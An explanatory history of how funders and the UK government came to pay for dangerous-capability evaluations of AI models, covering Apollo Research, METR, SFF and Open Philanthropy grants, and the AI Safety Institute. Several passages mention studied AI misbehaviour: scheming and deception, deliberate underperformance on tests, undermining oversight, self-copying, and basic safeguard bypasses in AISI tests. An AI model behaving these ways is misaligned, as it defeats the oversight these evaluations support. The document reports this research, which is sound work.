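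Apollo also expected that sufficiently capable models would eventually fool any test based on behaviour alone, so half of its programme was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It contrasted its "narrow and deep" approach with that of ARC Evals, which looked at a wider range of abilities and, at that point, mostly at behaviour. Apollo thought having two separate teams was useful even if their methods turned out to be the same.

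Apollo said in its launch post that it had enough funding to start but was $1.4 million short for its first year. It thought it could use another $4–6 million beyond that, and raised this estimate to $7–10 million on 4 June after revising its hiring plans. It was paying less than competitive salaries and would hire nobody new until it had covered the shortfall.

Apollo didn't name the donor of its starter funding in either version of its announcement. Its fiscal sponsor was Rethink Priorities, a research charity that let Apollo operate under its charitable status. Fiscal sponsors often pass on other people's donations, so Rethink Priorities may not have been the donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's regular rounds are an unlikely source, because its list of grants includes none to Apollo before the second half of 2023.

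In June 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* (2023), the foundation awarded Apollo $1,535,480 in startup funding, about $135,000 more than Apollo had said it lacked. A foundation would normally need more than a few weeks to assess a new organization and approve a grant of this size, so the two organizations had probably been talking before the announcement.

Open Philanthropy said that Apollo would research how to evaluate whether models were "aligned and safe", particularly by detecting deception. It was already willing to fund a new evaluation group about five months before its public call for proposals on LLM agents. Tallinn then gave Apollo $643,000 through SFF. In May 2024, Open Philanthropy gave Apollo $2,178,700 in general support, this time describing its focus as "capability evaluations, interpretability research, and governance".

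When Apollo launched, it was still planning its first evaluation experiments. Its founders had done related research elsewhere and had early results in interpretability, but Apollo received outside money before it evaluated anyone's model. The founders might have done the same work without Open Philanthropy's grant, since they had already assembled a team and chosen their research plan. The money is more likely to have affected how fast Apollo grew than what it set out to do.

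Apollo's founders had not decided whether to stay nonprofit. One reader of the announcement assumed that auditing AI models would be very lucrative. Apollo also saw commercial potential and mentioned selling audits, red-teaming and interpretability tools, but it worried that a company in this business would have bad incentives. An auditor that depends on its clients' fees might be reluctant to fail their models. Apollo said that philanthropic or public money would ideally cover all its costs.

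Apollo Research later took on a for-profit form, but it still receives charitable grants in addition to any commercial income. It is now Apollo Research PBC, a public benefit corporation, meaning a company with a public purpose written into its legal structure. In its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that Apollo receive $9,000 from Tallinn and $306,000 from Moskovitz. The fund limited the money to work on governance and on "scheming", in which an AI covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend.

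### Other early groups

Two more testing groups received their first SFF grants in the second half of 2023, in the same round as Apollo. Palisade Research, which demonstrates what AI systems could do if misused or out of control, received $370,000. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that also tests whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon, received $548,000. SFF attributes all three grants to Tallinn. These attributions are probably more reliable than those for the previous round, because in this round SFF lists separate amounts wherever the Future of Life Institute also contributed.

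Recommendations to the four groups through SFF have varied considerably from round to round:

| SFF round | ARC Evals / METR | Apollo Research | Palisade Research | SecureBio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, first half | $3,247,000 | none | none | none |
| 2023, second half | none | $643,000 | $370,000 | $548,000 |
| 2024 | $204,000 | $251,000 | $586,000 | $254,000 |
| 2025 | $548,000 | none | $1,133,000 | $754,000 |
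| 2026 | $2,201,000 | $315,000 | $1,842,000 | $927,000 |

The 2025 and 2026 totals include additional sums that SFF marks separately, and the 2026 totals combine both donors. All the figures are recommendations, and SFF warns in its round announcements that some grants may not be made.

SecureBio's figures are the hardest to interpret because the group works on pandemic defences as well as AI, and SFF's money was general support, so an unknown share of it paid for evaluations. SecureBio and Palisade may also have had earlier donors who did not go through SFF, so their first outside money arrived in 2023 or earlier.

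Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular that tests what AI models can do in cyberattacks, does not appear among the SFF grants. Its absence is weak evidence about when it first had money, because a company can also raise funds from investors or charge AI developers for its work, and a list of charitable grants would not include either.

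## When did philanthropic funders name evaluation as something they would pay for?

In October 2021, Open Philanthropy invited proposals to measure AI risks, including those from skills such as hacking. This was three months after OpenAI published its Codex tests and before ARC Evals existed. Measuring risks was a small part of a broad call on AI alignment, and few of the grants went to it. Large offers of funding mainly for evaluation came two years later, when the AI Safety Fund and Open Philanthropy announced theirs 16 days apart.

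### Measuring risks in 2021

Open Philanthropy's 2021 call offered money for research on large neural networks, the kind of AI system behind language models. It covered four areas: measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and making AI truthful and honest. Applicants could request up to $1 million for up to two years and had to apply by 10 January 2022. Beckstead and Bergal, who wrote the introduction, worried that systems learning from human approval might get feedback too poor to teach them the right thing, or might competently pursue an unintended goal in situations unlike their training.

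Steinhardt described the first of these separately, in *Measuring and forecasting risks*. He defined a measurement as any reproducible quantity, such as a test score or a curve showing how performance changes with a model's size. A single anecdote or a thought experiment didn't count. He thought researchers had not yet found ways to measure many of the most important AI risks, and that doing so would be real progress.

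Most of Steinhardt's examples concerned training that goes wrong. A coding assistant might write correct code for a user who seems to be a professional but buggy code for one who seems to be a beginner. Steinhardt treated the model's failure to give the better answer it was capable of as a sign that it was not trying to do what its user wanted. A test for this would be an alignment evaluation in the terms Shevlane and colleagues later used.

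Steinhardt also asked for work on capabilities that emerge unexpectedly as models grow. Some skills improve quickly with size and others slowly, and he wanted to know how long a skill takes to go from barely noticeable to superhuman. Researchers would have to look for early signs, because by the time a dangerous skill was obvious it might be too late to prepare. He listed deception, hacking, acquiring resources, and modeling the training process as risky capabilities to track.

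That list is close to what evaluators went on to test. Deception and cyber-offence are among the nine capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues published in May 2023, and ARC Evals built its first tests around gathering resources. Steinhardt credits "input from Beth Barnes", who was leading ARC Evals the following year. Her input may have been anything from a few comments to a large part of the text, but at least one founder of independent evaluation helped describe the work before a funder offered to pay for it.

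In late 2021, a researcher could therefore have applied to Open Philanthropy for money to test whether a model could hack. The call covered such work in only a few sentences within one of its four research directions, and its title did not indicate this.

### Two grantees out of 24

Open Philanthropy made the awards in April 2022. A 2022 copy of its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists 24 recipients and a total of $14,459,002. Only two recipients, David McAllester of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago and Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan, are listed under measuring and forecasting risks, compared with seven each under human feedback and truthful AI. Open Philanthropy gave no individual amounts or project descriptions, so the two grants may not have involved dangerous capabilities.

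Other accounts of the same round put it at $15.7 million. That figure comes from a later version of the notice, in which Open Philanthropy gives $15,700,072 and says it updated the amount in March 2024. The later version also adds three professors (Surya Ganguli, Daniel Kang and David Krueger) and removes all four people listed without an institution, leaving 23 names. In both versions, Open Philanthropy writes only that recipients "include" these people, so either list may be incomplete. The number listed under measuring risks stayed at two.

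Open Philanthropy did not explain why it made so few grants for the first direction on its list. Perhaps few people applied. Hardly anyone outside the AI companies was testing language models for dangerous skills in early 2022, and an academic would have found it easier to propose a project in interpretability or human feedback, which had more papers to build on.

### A prize that disappeared

The next offer came from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, which announced a competition for safety benchmark ideas in 2022. *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas* offered $50,000 to $100,000 per prize and a total of $100,000 to $500,000, depending on the quality of the entries. Entrants had until August 2023 to submit a short write-up explaining how their benchmark would work, and they didn't have to build it. The judges were Dan Hendrycks, Collin Burns and Paul Christiano, and Christiano's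 organization already housed ARC Evals or was about to.

The organizers wanted benchmarks that would help reduce existential risk, but they mostly asked for measures of progress in safety research. Their four categories were alignment, robustness, monitoring and the use of machine learning to handle broader risks. Monitoring, which they described as discovering unintended model functionality, was the closest to dangerous-capability evaluation.

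According to the Center for AI Safety, the money came from the regranting program of the Future Fund. The Future Fund was the philanthropic fund of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. Nick Beckstead, who had co-written Open Philanthropy's 2021 call, had moved to the Future Fund by then. He wrote that its whole team had resigned and that another of its competitions, with prizes of up to $1.5 million, was very unlikely to pay out. One reader commenting on the Center for AI Safety's announcement of the benchmark prize asked about the news from FTX, and another later reported that the organizers had cancelled the competition. The second reader, who had no part in the decision, thought the funding had been cut. FTX's collapse is the obvious explanation, and the prize probably never paid for a benchmark.

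The Center for AI Safety tried again in March 2024 with SafeBench, a competition that offered $250,000 in total, with three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. By then the center had a different backer, Schmidt Sciences, and wanted finished benchmarks instead of ideas.

### The AI Safety Fund

On 25 October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had set up. The companies and four philanthropic partners had committed more than $10 million. The partners were Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the Packard Foundation, which had not yet formally committed its money, according to a footnote in OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023).

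The fund was to focus mainly on new model evaluations and red-teaming techniques to test for "potentially dangerous capabilities of frontier systems". Steinhardt had listed such capabilities among many other things to measure, but testing for them was the fund's main purpose. Its announcement is therefore a strong candidate for the first to name dangerous-capability evaluation as a funding category.

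The fund is a less clear case of philanthropy because four of its eight backers were companies that made the models, and the announcement did not say how much each backer gave. The companies connected the fund to a pledge they had made at the White House that summer to help outsiders find weaknesses in their systems. They kept some distance from the grants by having the Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, run the fund. An advisory committee would include outside experts, grantmakers and experts from AI companies.

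The first grants came about six months later, in April 2024. The companies had promised a call for proposals within a few months, but the Meridian Institute gave the first round to researchers it had approached itself. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* says the money was for new methods of evaluation, red-teaming and benchmarking. The fund would pay only for research on models already in use, so ARC Evals' tests of GPT-4 before its release would not have qualified.

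The fund invited open applications in late 2024. It asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content, and received more than 100. In December 2025, Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients, who had received more than $5 million between them. Several projects fit the definition of a dangerous-capability evaluation:

- SecureBio is assessing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm.
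- The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is evaluating the cybersecurity risks of agents that can operate a computer.
- Morgan State University is comparing people's performance in cybersecurity with and without AI tools, which makes it an uplift study.
- Nemesys Insights is building a benchmark and running an uplift study of its own.

Not all of the $5 million went to evaluation, even though evaluation was the fund's stated priority. Apollo Research received money to build monitors that watch agents for scheming, and the California Institute of Technology, another grantee, is using AI to detect biological threats.

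The arrangement that kept the companies at a distance ended when the Meridian Institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum has managed the fund directly since then and plans to spend what remains on narrow research projects that address urgent problems in AI safety and security.

Anthropic also pays for outside evaluations. In *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations*, it invites proposals for tests tied to its own safety levels, other measures of advanced capabilities, and tools that help people build evaluations. Because this is a company buying tests it can use, it is weak evidence of when philanthropists took an interest.

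### Open Philanthropy's call for agent benchmarks

Open Philanthropy published its call on 10 November 2023, 16 days after the companies announced the AI Safety Fund. But it may have made its decision before the companies made theirs. In late July and early August, Ajeya Cotra, who led the effort, wrote a four-page description of the projects she expected to fund.

Cotra (2023), in *Two New Requests for Proposals*, presented the call for proposals as a way to settle a disagreement. Some experts expected AI to outperform human professionals at nearly everything within decades, while others expected it to make a modest difference and then stall. Existing benchmarks couldn't show who was right, because most of them tested chatbots on self-contained questions. Open Philanthropy wanted harder tests for agents, and hoped that high scores would worry sceptics and low scores would reassure people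 who expected a catastrophe soon.

A second call, published the same day, covered other research on the real-world impact of language models, such as surveys, forecasts and trials of how much AI helps people at work. It was much smaller, and closed after $2 million in grants, according to a May 2024 note in Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*.

#### What a project had to produce

Projects eligible for the benchmark call had to deliver a set of tasks in which an agent pursues a goal by interacting with something outside itself, and results from at least one agent that had tried them. The tasks could involve people. Open Philanthropy gave the example of an agent that must prepare a meal for four on a fixed budget by ordering the ingredients and hiring someone to cook. It would not pay for better agents, question-and-answer tests of plain language models, or tests of whether a model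 refuses harmful requests. Grants would range from $300,000 to $3 million over six months to two years, including computing costs.

The foundation judged proposals by what it called the "three Cs". The first was construct validity, a term from psychology for how closely a measurement reflects what it is supposed to measure. Tests of AI agents were supposed to measure the agents' likely effect on the real world, so Open Philanthropy preferred tasks that come up in a real profession or in causing real harm, such as stealing someone's identity. It was open to tests set in games but held them to a higher standard, because sceptics and believers would draw different conclusions from the same score at chess.

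Second, the hardest tasks had to be consequential. A wide range of researchers should agree that an agent able to do them would have a huge economic impact or pose a serious danger. The foundation cited AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman's proposal to ask an AI system to make a million dollars, but set a lower minimum, which was that at least one task should take a human expert a few hours or more.

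The third criterion was a continuous scale. Scores on several benchmarks had recently jumped from below 10% to above 50%, and such jumps give little warning of what is coming. Open Philanthropy didn't know how to prevent this, but it suggested that testers could give partial credit for an unfinished task, start the agent halfway through, or count how often a human had to help. They could also include many easier tasks that resemble parts of the hardest one. For a phishing test, these might be researching a person online, writing the email, and copying a login page.

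In return, applicants could give up several things that benchmark designers usually want. A task could cost thousands of dollars to run, need a human to grade it, and give different results each time. A benchmark might have only ten or twenty tasks, compared with the 812 in WebArena, a well-known test of agents on websites.

#### A model project that could not apply

Open Philanthropy's examples of eligible work included METR's tasks and the autonomy tests in Anthropic's safety policy. It also pointed applicants to METR's free tools for building new tasks. The foundation edited the page after publication, probably adding the sentence about AISI's use of METR's task format, since AISI began only in November 2023.

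There is better evidence that evaluators' work shaped the call from the start. On 14 November 2023, four days after publishing the call, Cotra wrote in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (2023) that the benchmarks she wanted were similar to recent work by ARC Evals. She had used almost the same words in an email to other researchers before the call came out. So the funder had seen an independent group do this work before asking others to do more of it.

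Cotra disclosed that ARC Evals was ineligible to apply because she was married to Christiano, who ran its parent organization. For this call, at least, the obstacle was on the funder's side, whatever METR's own preference was.

### What $25 million paid for

Open Philanthropy closed the call in July 2024 after making $25 million in grants. The largest grant listed below went to FutureHouse, which received $2,946,250 over two years according to Good Ventures' *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development*. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, funds many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends.

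| Recipient | Grant | What the benchmark measures | Grant notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | $2,946,250 | Biology research and development | Good Ventures |
| Stanford University | $2,937,000 | Cyberattack skills | Good Ventures |
| New York University | $2,077,350 | Cyber operations | Good Ventures |
| University of Maryland | $1,721,079 | Cybersecurity skills | Open Philanthropy |
| Center for Open Science | $1,700,000 | Evaluating, repeating and conducting scientific research | Open Philanthropy |
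| Algorithmic Research Group | $1,052,500 | Speeding up AI research | Good Ventures |
| University of Illinois Foundation | $800,000 | Hacking | Open Philanthropy |
| Cambridge in America | $517,693 | Data science | Open Philanthropy |
| Straumli | $400,000 | Cyberattack skills | Open Philanthropy |

Five of these nine grants, with more than half of the money, went to cybersecurity. Others fit the definition of a dangerous-capability evaluation less well. Being good at data science doesn't make an agent dangerous, though the skill could help speed up AI research. Open Philanthropy had asked for benchmarks of whether agents could replace large numbers of workers or speed up technology, as well as whether they could kill thousands of people or cause billions of dollars in damage. Counting all $25 million as funding for dangerous-capability evaluations would therefore overstate the total.

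One benchmark grant appears to be older than the call it was made under. Open Philanthropy's list of grants from the call includes $397,350 to Matthew Kenney for a benchmark of how well agents could speed up AI research. The Algorithmic Research Group's 2024 grant was for a project with the same description, and Good Ventures says it followed support from September 2023. If that support was Kenney's grant, as seems likely, the foundation funded a benchmark about two months before it invited applications. It also kept funding benchmarks after the call closed. Daniel Kang, who led the hacking project at Illinois, received another $265,000 nine months later, in April 2025, according to Good Ventures' *Daniel Kang — LLM Hacking Benchmarks*.

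Most of the recipients were established institutions, and none of the nine was an evaluation organization like METR or Apollo. The subject was new to some of them. In the 2022 alignment round, Kang had received money for work on human feedback, and He He of New York University for work on truthful AI. Two years later they were helping to build benchmarks for hacking and cyber operations. The call may have drawn them towards evaluation, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also come out in between, giving language-model researchers a reason to reconsider their plans.

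Government testers quickly began using at least two of the benchmarks. Stanford's Cybench consists of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. FutureHouse's LAB-Bench covers skills that biologists use, such as designing protocols and interpreting tables and figures. FutureHouse published 80% of its questions and kept the rest private to check whether a model had seen the answers in training. By early 2025, both AISI and its American counterpart had used Cybench and LAB-Bench to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

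LAB-Bench is a slightly odd product of Open Philanthropy's call, which ruled out question-and-answer tests. The *LAB-Bench* entry in Inspect Evals, AISI's library of evaluations, describes it as testing how well language models and agents answer questions about scientific research. Answering such questions is different from doing laboratory work, but Open Philanthropy allowed tasks that a plain model could in theory do, provided that the researchers ran them on an agent.

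### Do benchmarks speed up AI?

A benchmark also gives AI developers a target. If it shows that agents can nearly do a valuable job, investors may put in more money, and researchers can use the scores to see which designs work best. Many people who wanted dangerous-capability evaluations also thought AI was advancing too fast to be safe, so for them this was a serious objection to funding benchmarks at all.

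Cotra accepted that the call would probably bring powerful AI somewhat closer, but she thought better measurements were worth it. They could convince people that dangerous systems were near, if that was true, and companies and governments could tie safety precautions to the results. But she also worried about the "unilateralist's curse", the possibility that when many people can each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic will take it even though most others think it is a mistake.

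So before publishing the call, she surveyed 47 experienced people who worked full-time on existential risk from AI, and 30 replied. Twenty-five were positive or leaned positive, four had no idea, and one leaned negative. The answers were less confident than that sounds, since eleven people said their first instinct was to feel torn.

Oliver Habryka, who leaned positive, commented that his view depended on whether the grants would pay for research that made agents better. Small experiments costing less than $1 million seemed fine to him, but a $5 million training run did not. Jonathan Uesato was more confident about tests of dangerous capabilities than about the broader tests in the call, because the broader ones do more to advance AI in general. Nate Soares had no idea whether the call was good or bad. He thought evaluations might create a false sense of security, and that nobody had a workable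 plan for what to do when a test found something dangerous. His doubts had little to do with speeding up AI.

The survey is fair evidence that Cotra was not overriding her peers, but weaker evidence that the benefits outweigh the costs, because she chose the respondents and asked them to ignore what else the money could have done. She tried to include people from different schools of thought, but those who agreed to be named included her husband and Beckstead, a former colleague.

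The objection came up again when Open Philanthropy announced its grants. Princeton University received $1,045,620 for a software engineering benchmark, and Carnegie Mellon University received $547,452 for one based on office work on the web. A critic pointed out that the professors leading both projects also developed agents. One of them, Graham Neubig, had co-founded a company that built an open-source AI software engineer. The same point applies to FutureHouse, which the critic did not mention and whose stated mission is to build semi-autonomous AI scientists.

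Max Nadeau, who helped write the call, had addressed this in the foundation's webinar. He said that a team has to build a decent agent to find out what current models can do, but that he expected most of the effort to go into measuring performance rather than raising it. He suggested in his slides that researchers could keep some benchmarks private to reduce the risk.

This answer is reasonable for a hacking test but less convincing for a software engineering benchmark, since companies are keen to improve at software engineering and a public benchmark lets them measure their progress. But companies had strong commercial reasons to build better coding agents anyway, and other benchmarks to compete on. The grants probably made little difference to the speed of AI development, though nobody has a good way to check.

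### The 2025 call

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy published a call for grant applications with capability evaluations in its name. According to its announcement, it offered $200,000 to $5 million per grant and took applications until 1 April. The foundation's reason for funding this work had changed since 2023, when it wanted to settle an argument about how capable AI would become. By 2025 companies had promised to take precautions if their models passed certain thresholds, and Coefficient Giving warned in *Capability evaluations are not on track* that the tests were not good enough to support those promises.

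For benchmarks, the foundation narrowed its subject to global catastrophic risks and raised the difficulty. In 2023 its hardest tasks were supposed to take an expert a few hours. In 2025 they would probably have to challenge world-class experts for days or more, because models were already close to the top of some existing tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten humans in two of five categories on LAB-Bench, less than a year after FutureHouse got its grant. Open Philanthropy was most interested in four capabilities:

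- doing AI research and development;
- adapting quickly to unfamiliar, hostile environments;
- undermining human oversight, for instance by scheming or persuasion;
- carrying out cyberattacks from beginning to end.

It wanted tests that could "rule in" a danger, meaning tests hard enough that a model's success would be convincing evidence of a serious threat. Early evaluations, such as ARC Evals' tests of GPT-4, were mostly useful for ruling a danger out, since passing an easy test doesn't show that a model is dangerous.

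The call also covered the science of evaluation. A test measures what a model can do with a particular prompt and set of tools, and better tools can raise the score without any change to the model. Open Philanthropy wanted research on how large these gains are, whether cheap tests can predict the results of expensive ones, and whether a developer could train a model to do badly on a dangerous-capability test without anyone noticing.

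Finally, Open Philanthropy offered to pay for better ways to let outsiders test models. The security companies need to protect their most powerful systems from theft makes it harder to give evaluators access. A company might solve this by running an outsider's test on its own machines and using cryptography or sealed hardware to prove that it ran the test honestly on the right model. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that this would need significant breakthroughs to work for the largest models.

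A week before the deadline, a foundation staff member wrote in *Evals projects I’d like to see, and a call to apply* that the foundation had received many strong proposals for benchmarks, but that there was still a lot of easy progress to make on outside access and the science of evaluation.

In June 2025 the University of California, Berkeley, received $3,390,000 over three years for another benchmark, led by the computer scientist Dawn Song, that tests every stage of a cyberattack. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark* attributes the grant to the 2025 call. Like most of the earlier recipients, Berkeley was an established university rather than a new evaluation group.

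People who run evaluations again commented on drafts of the call. This time they were Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Geoffrey Irving of AISI; in 2023 they were Barnes and Christiano. The call has since closed. Coefficient Giving's web page for it lists no successor and directs people with other ideas to the funder's broader calls on AI governance and technical AI safety.

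## When did governments start asking for evaluation, and when did they pay for it?

The UK was probably the first government to pay for dangerous-capability evaluations of leading language models. It committed £100 million to an AI taskforce in April 2023, initially planning to spend the money on infrastructure and public services. By the autumn the taskforce had hired researchers to evaluate models and was paying outside companies to help. The United States set up a similar institute that November with much less money.

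Governments also began asking AI companies for tests, or for access to models, in the summer of 2023, mostly through voluntary promises and later through law. They left companies to pay for their own testing.

### Earlier money for robust AI

Public funding for testing AI systems began earlier. In 2019 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military, announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception. The programme's researchers studied how attackers could fool machine-learning systems and how to defend against these attacks. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign might make a self-driving car misread it.

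The DARPA programme belongs more to the history of security testing than to the history of dangerous-capability evaluation. A system that misreads a stop sign can kill someone, but the cause is a failure of the system rather than a dangerous capability.

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, announced in August 2023, is harder to classify. Teams competed to build AI systems that find and repair software flaws, and the ability to find flaws is also useful to attackers. But DARPA was paying for better defensive tools, and anything the contest revealed about the danger of AI was a by-product.

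### The UK's £100 million

The UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in March 2023, in an update to its foreign and defence policy. Foundation models are large AI systems, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that people can use for many tasks. On 24 April, the government announced the taskforce's first £100 million in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. Ministers said the taskforce would spend the money on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months.

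In April 2023, ministers wanted the UK to become a "global standard bearer for AI safety", and they expected the taskforce to work with industry on making models safe and reliable. But they gave most of their attention to economic growth, healthcare, education and national control over the technology, and they did not mention evaluation. The sum they announced is the correct figure for UK evaluation funding, although evaluation was not its stated purpose at the time.

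The taskforce's purpose had changed by 18 June, when the government named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. Safety research ahead of an international summit that autumn would be a key focus for the coming months, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. AI companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models, partly to "help build better evaluations". Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

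The taskforce still had only its initial £100 million. The government had funded evaluation by redirecting part of a budget it had announced eight weeks earlier for another purpose.

In September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. Hogarth wrote in its first progress report that its mission was to build a research team inside government that could evaluate the risks of the most advanced AI (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). He gave cyberattacks and biological threats as examples, and argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests because companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework".

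In June 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the taskforce, employed only one researcher with experience of frontier AI. Nitarshan Rajkumar had paused his PhD to join in April. AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) describes him as the technology secretary's policy adviser on AI, so DSIT probably had no evaluation team before that summer.

Hogarth tracked his progress by adding up the staff's years of experience in frontier AI. The total rose from 3 years in June to 50 in early September and 150 by the end of October. This measure is odd because one professor can add as much as several younger engineers, and it doesn't show how many people were running tests. Recruitment was hard. Hogarth wrote that the government could not match the pay at AI companies, so it had to compete "on mission".

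### Partners and contracts

The taskforce named its first partners in the September report. ARC Evals would help it assess risks "just beyond the frontier" before the summit. Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, would study how advanced AI might affect cyberattacks. Heidy Khlaaf, who had earlier led the safety evaluation of Codex at OpenAI, led that work. The taskforce would also work with the nonprofits RAND and Redwood Research.

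Some of the other partnerships had little to do with dangerous capabilities. The Center for AI Safety was to help the taskforce reach other scientists, and the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project joined on secondment to develop "social evaluations". The taskforce didn't say which partners it was paying or how much. Its announcement of a partnership with ARC Evals is therefore only weak evidence that the government paid for the group's expertise, though it is good evidence that the government wanted it.

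*Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks*, published by IT Security Guru on 20 October 2023, describes "new contracts" with Advai, Gryphon Scientific and Faculty AI. According to CFOtech UK, Faculty would examine how much language models could improve the abilities of a "novice bad actor", and how future systems might increase that risk. Uplift studies address this question, so Faculty's work fits the definition of a dangerous-capability evaluation well. Gryphon was a consultancy in the physical and life sciences, and Advai specialized in finding weaknesses in AI systems.

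These contracts are the earliest firm evidence of the UK government paying outsiders for this sort of work. Earlier payments are possible, since the first partnerships predate the contracts by at least six weeks. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, had publicly welcomed the £100 million in April, when the government still planned to spend it on other things.

On 30 October the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) added Apollo Research and OpenMined, bringing its partners to 11. Apollo, which had launched five months earlier, was helping the taskforce understand how people might lose control of AI systems. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds tools for managing access to data and models, was working on technical infrastructure for safety research.

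People also moved between these groups. Paul Christiano sat on the UK taskforce's advisory board while running the Alignment Research Center, which still housed ARC Evals. David Krueger, one of the professors Open Philanthropy listed in its 2022 alignment round, helped plan the taskforce's research. The taskforce also hired researchers from Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, which depended on philanthropy.

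### A permanent institute

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced on 26 October 2023 that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute (AISI). A week later, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) put evaluation first among AISI's three functions, ahead of basic safety research and sharing information. AISI would test whether models could help people commit cybercrime, do chemistry or biology that could be misused, or acquire weapons. It would also test whether models could deceive their operators or copy themselves, abilities ARC Evals had been studying since 2022.

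AISI's planned tests covered bias, psychological harm and the effects of AI on democracy as well as dangerous capabilities. It would not certify any system as safe, regulate companies or take responsibility for their release decisions.

In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, technology secretary Michelle Donelan (2023) gave two reasons for a government to run evaluations. She wrote that companies' own safety research had no common standard, and argued that only governments could run evaluations on national security, because these required very sensitive knowledge and could have "legal ramifications for private actors".

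National security is the strongest argument for public funding in particular, because a foundation can pay for a hacking benchmark but can't give a university access to classified information about weapons. Donelan overstated this argument, though, since OpenAI had already brought in specialists on nuclear and biological risks to test GPT-4. Outsiders could do some of this work, but they couldn't check their results against classified information.

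DSIT promised to keep funding AISI at the taskforce's 2024–25 level each year for the rest of the decade, provided AISI could show that it still needed the money. It also claimed that the initial £100 million made the UK the largest government funder of AI safety. That was an overstatement, because the £100 million was also meant for two other parts of the taskforce's job, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening British AI. Those stayed with DSIT when AISI took over the research.

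### From a promise to a testing programme

AISI soon had enough people to run its own tests. It had two dozen researchers and 22 partner organizations in early 2024, according to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, and more than 30 technical researchers by May. It had also begun testing companies' models before release. In April 2024 it tested publicly available models on cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous action, and safeguards, and found that even basic attempts to get around the safeguards worked.

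AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models by December 2025, according to its director at the time (Beaumont, 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*). Its tests that year included a benchmark for early signs of self-replication and methods for detecting when a model deliberately does badly. AISI now has more than 100 technical staff, though some work on keeping AI under control or making society more resilient to it.

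In May 2024, AISI also released Inspect, free software that other testers can use to run evaluations. A university or small nonprofit that uses Inspect benefits from public spending that isn't in lists of grants, so those lists understate the UK's support for evaluation outside government.

### Paying outsiders to build tests

On 5 November 2024, a year after it began, AISI announced a bounty programme that would pay members of the public to build evaluations. Its call for applications described the programme as a bounty for "dangerous capabilities evaluation" and agent software. This is a clear case of a government naming such evaluation as a funding category. AISI wanted tests of autonomous systems, such as tests of whether a model could copy itself across the internet. It also offered to buy or license scaffolding, the software that helps a model use tools and recover from mistakes.

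Applicants first submitted a design for a test. Applicants whose designs were accepted received £2,000 for computing and then built the test. AISI would pay a bounty only if the finished test met its criteria. It expected to pay £100–200 for each hour of development, or about £3,000–15,000 for a successful test, with more for exceptional work.

These sums are small compared with the $300,000 minimum that Open Philanthropy had set for its agent benchmarks a year earlier. A skilled programmer could take part in the evenings, but a bounty was too small to start an organization with, particularly since an applicant whose test failed would receive only the money for computing. But AISI was buying exactly what it needed. It extended the deadline by two weeks because more people were interested than it had expected.

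METR had helped AISI with the programme, and AISI pointed applicants to the work of Kinniment and colleagues as an example. The government was paying for more tests of a kind that independent evaluators had already shown how to build.

AISI's larger grants were mostly for work other than evaluations. In October 2024 it opened a programme on "systemic AI safety", meaning how society could withstand the effects of AI, with up to £200,000 for each project. AISI described model evaluations as only one component of that effort. Computer Weekly reported that the programme was run jointly with UK Research and Innovation (the government's main research funder) and the Alan Turing Institute.

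After changing its name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025, AISI opened a £5 million Challenge Fund, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £200,000. AISI's public notice for the fund listed evaluations alongside tools and ways of reducing risk. Researchers could apply to build an evaluation, but they were competing with people who wanted to make models safer.

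AISI says it can now mobilize more than £15 million in grants to speed up solutions. Only part of that could have gone to dangerous-capability evaluations. The UK has mostly tested models with its own staff and has spent much less on helping outside evaluators grow. METR thanks AISI among its supporters but doesn't give an amount or a date.

### How large is the budget now?

AISI's budget for the 2025–26 financial year was £66 million. DSIT (2025) planned to cut this by about 9%, before inflation, to £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30, a total of £240 million. DSIT said the money was for maintaining AISI's existing operations. It called these figures a guide, since it can move money between programmes and years.

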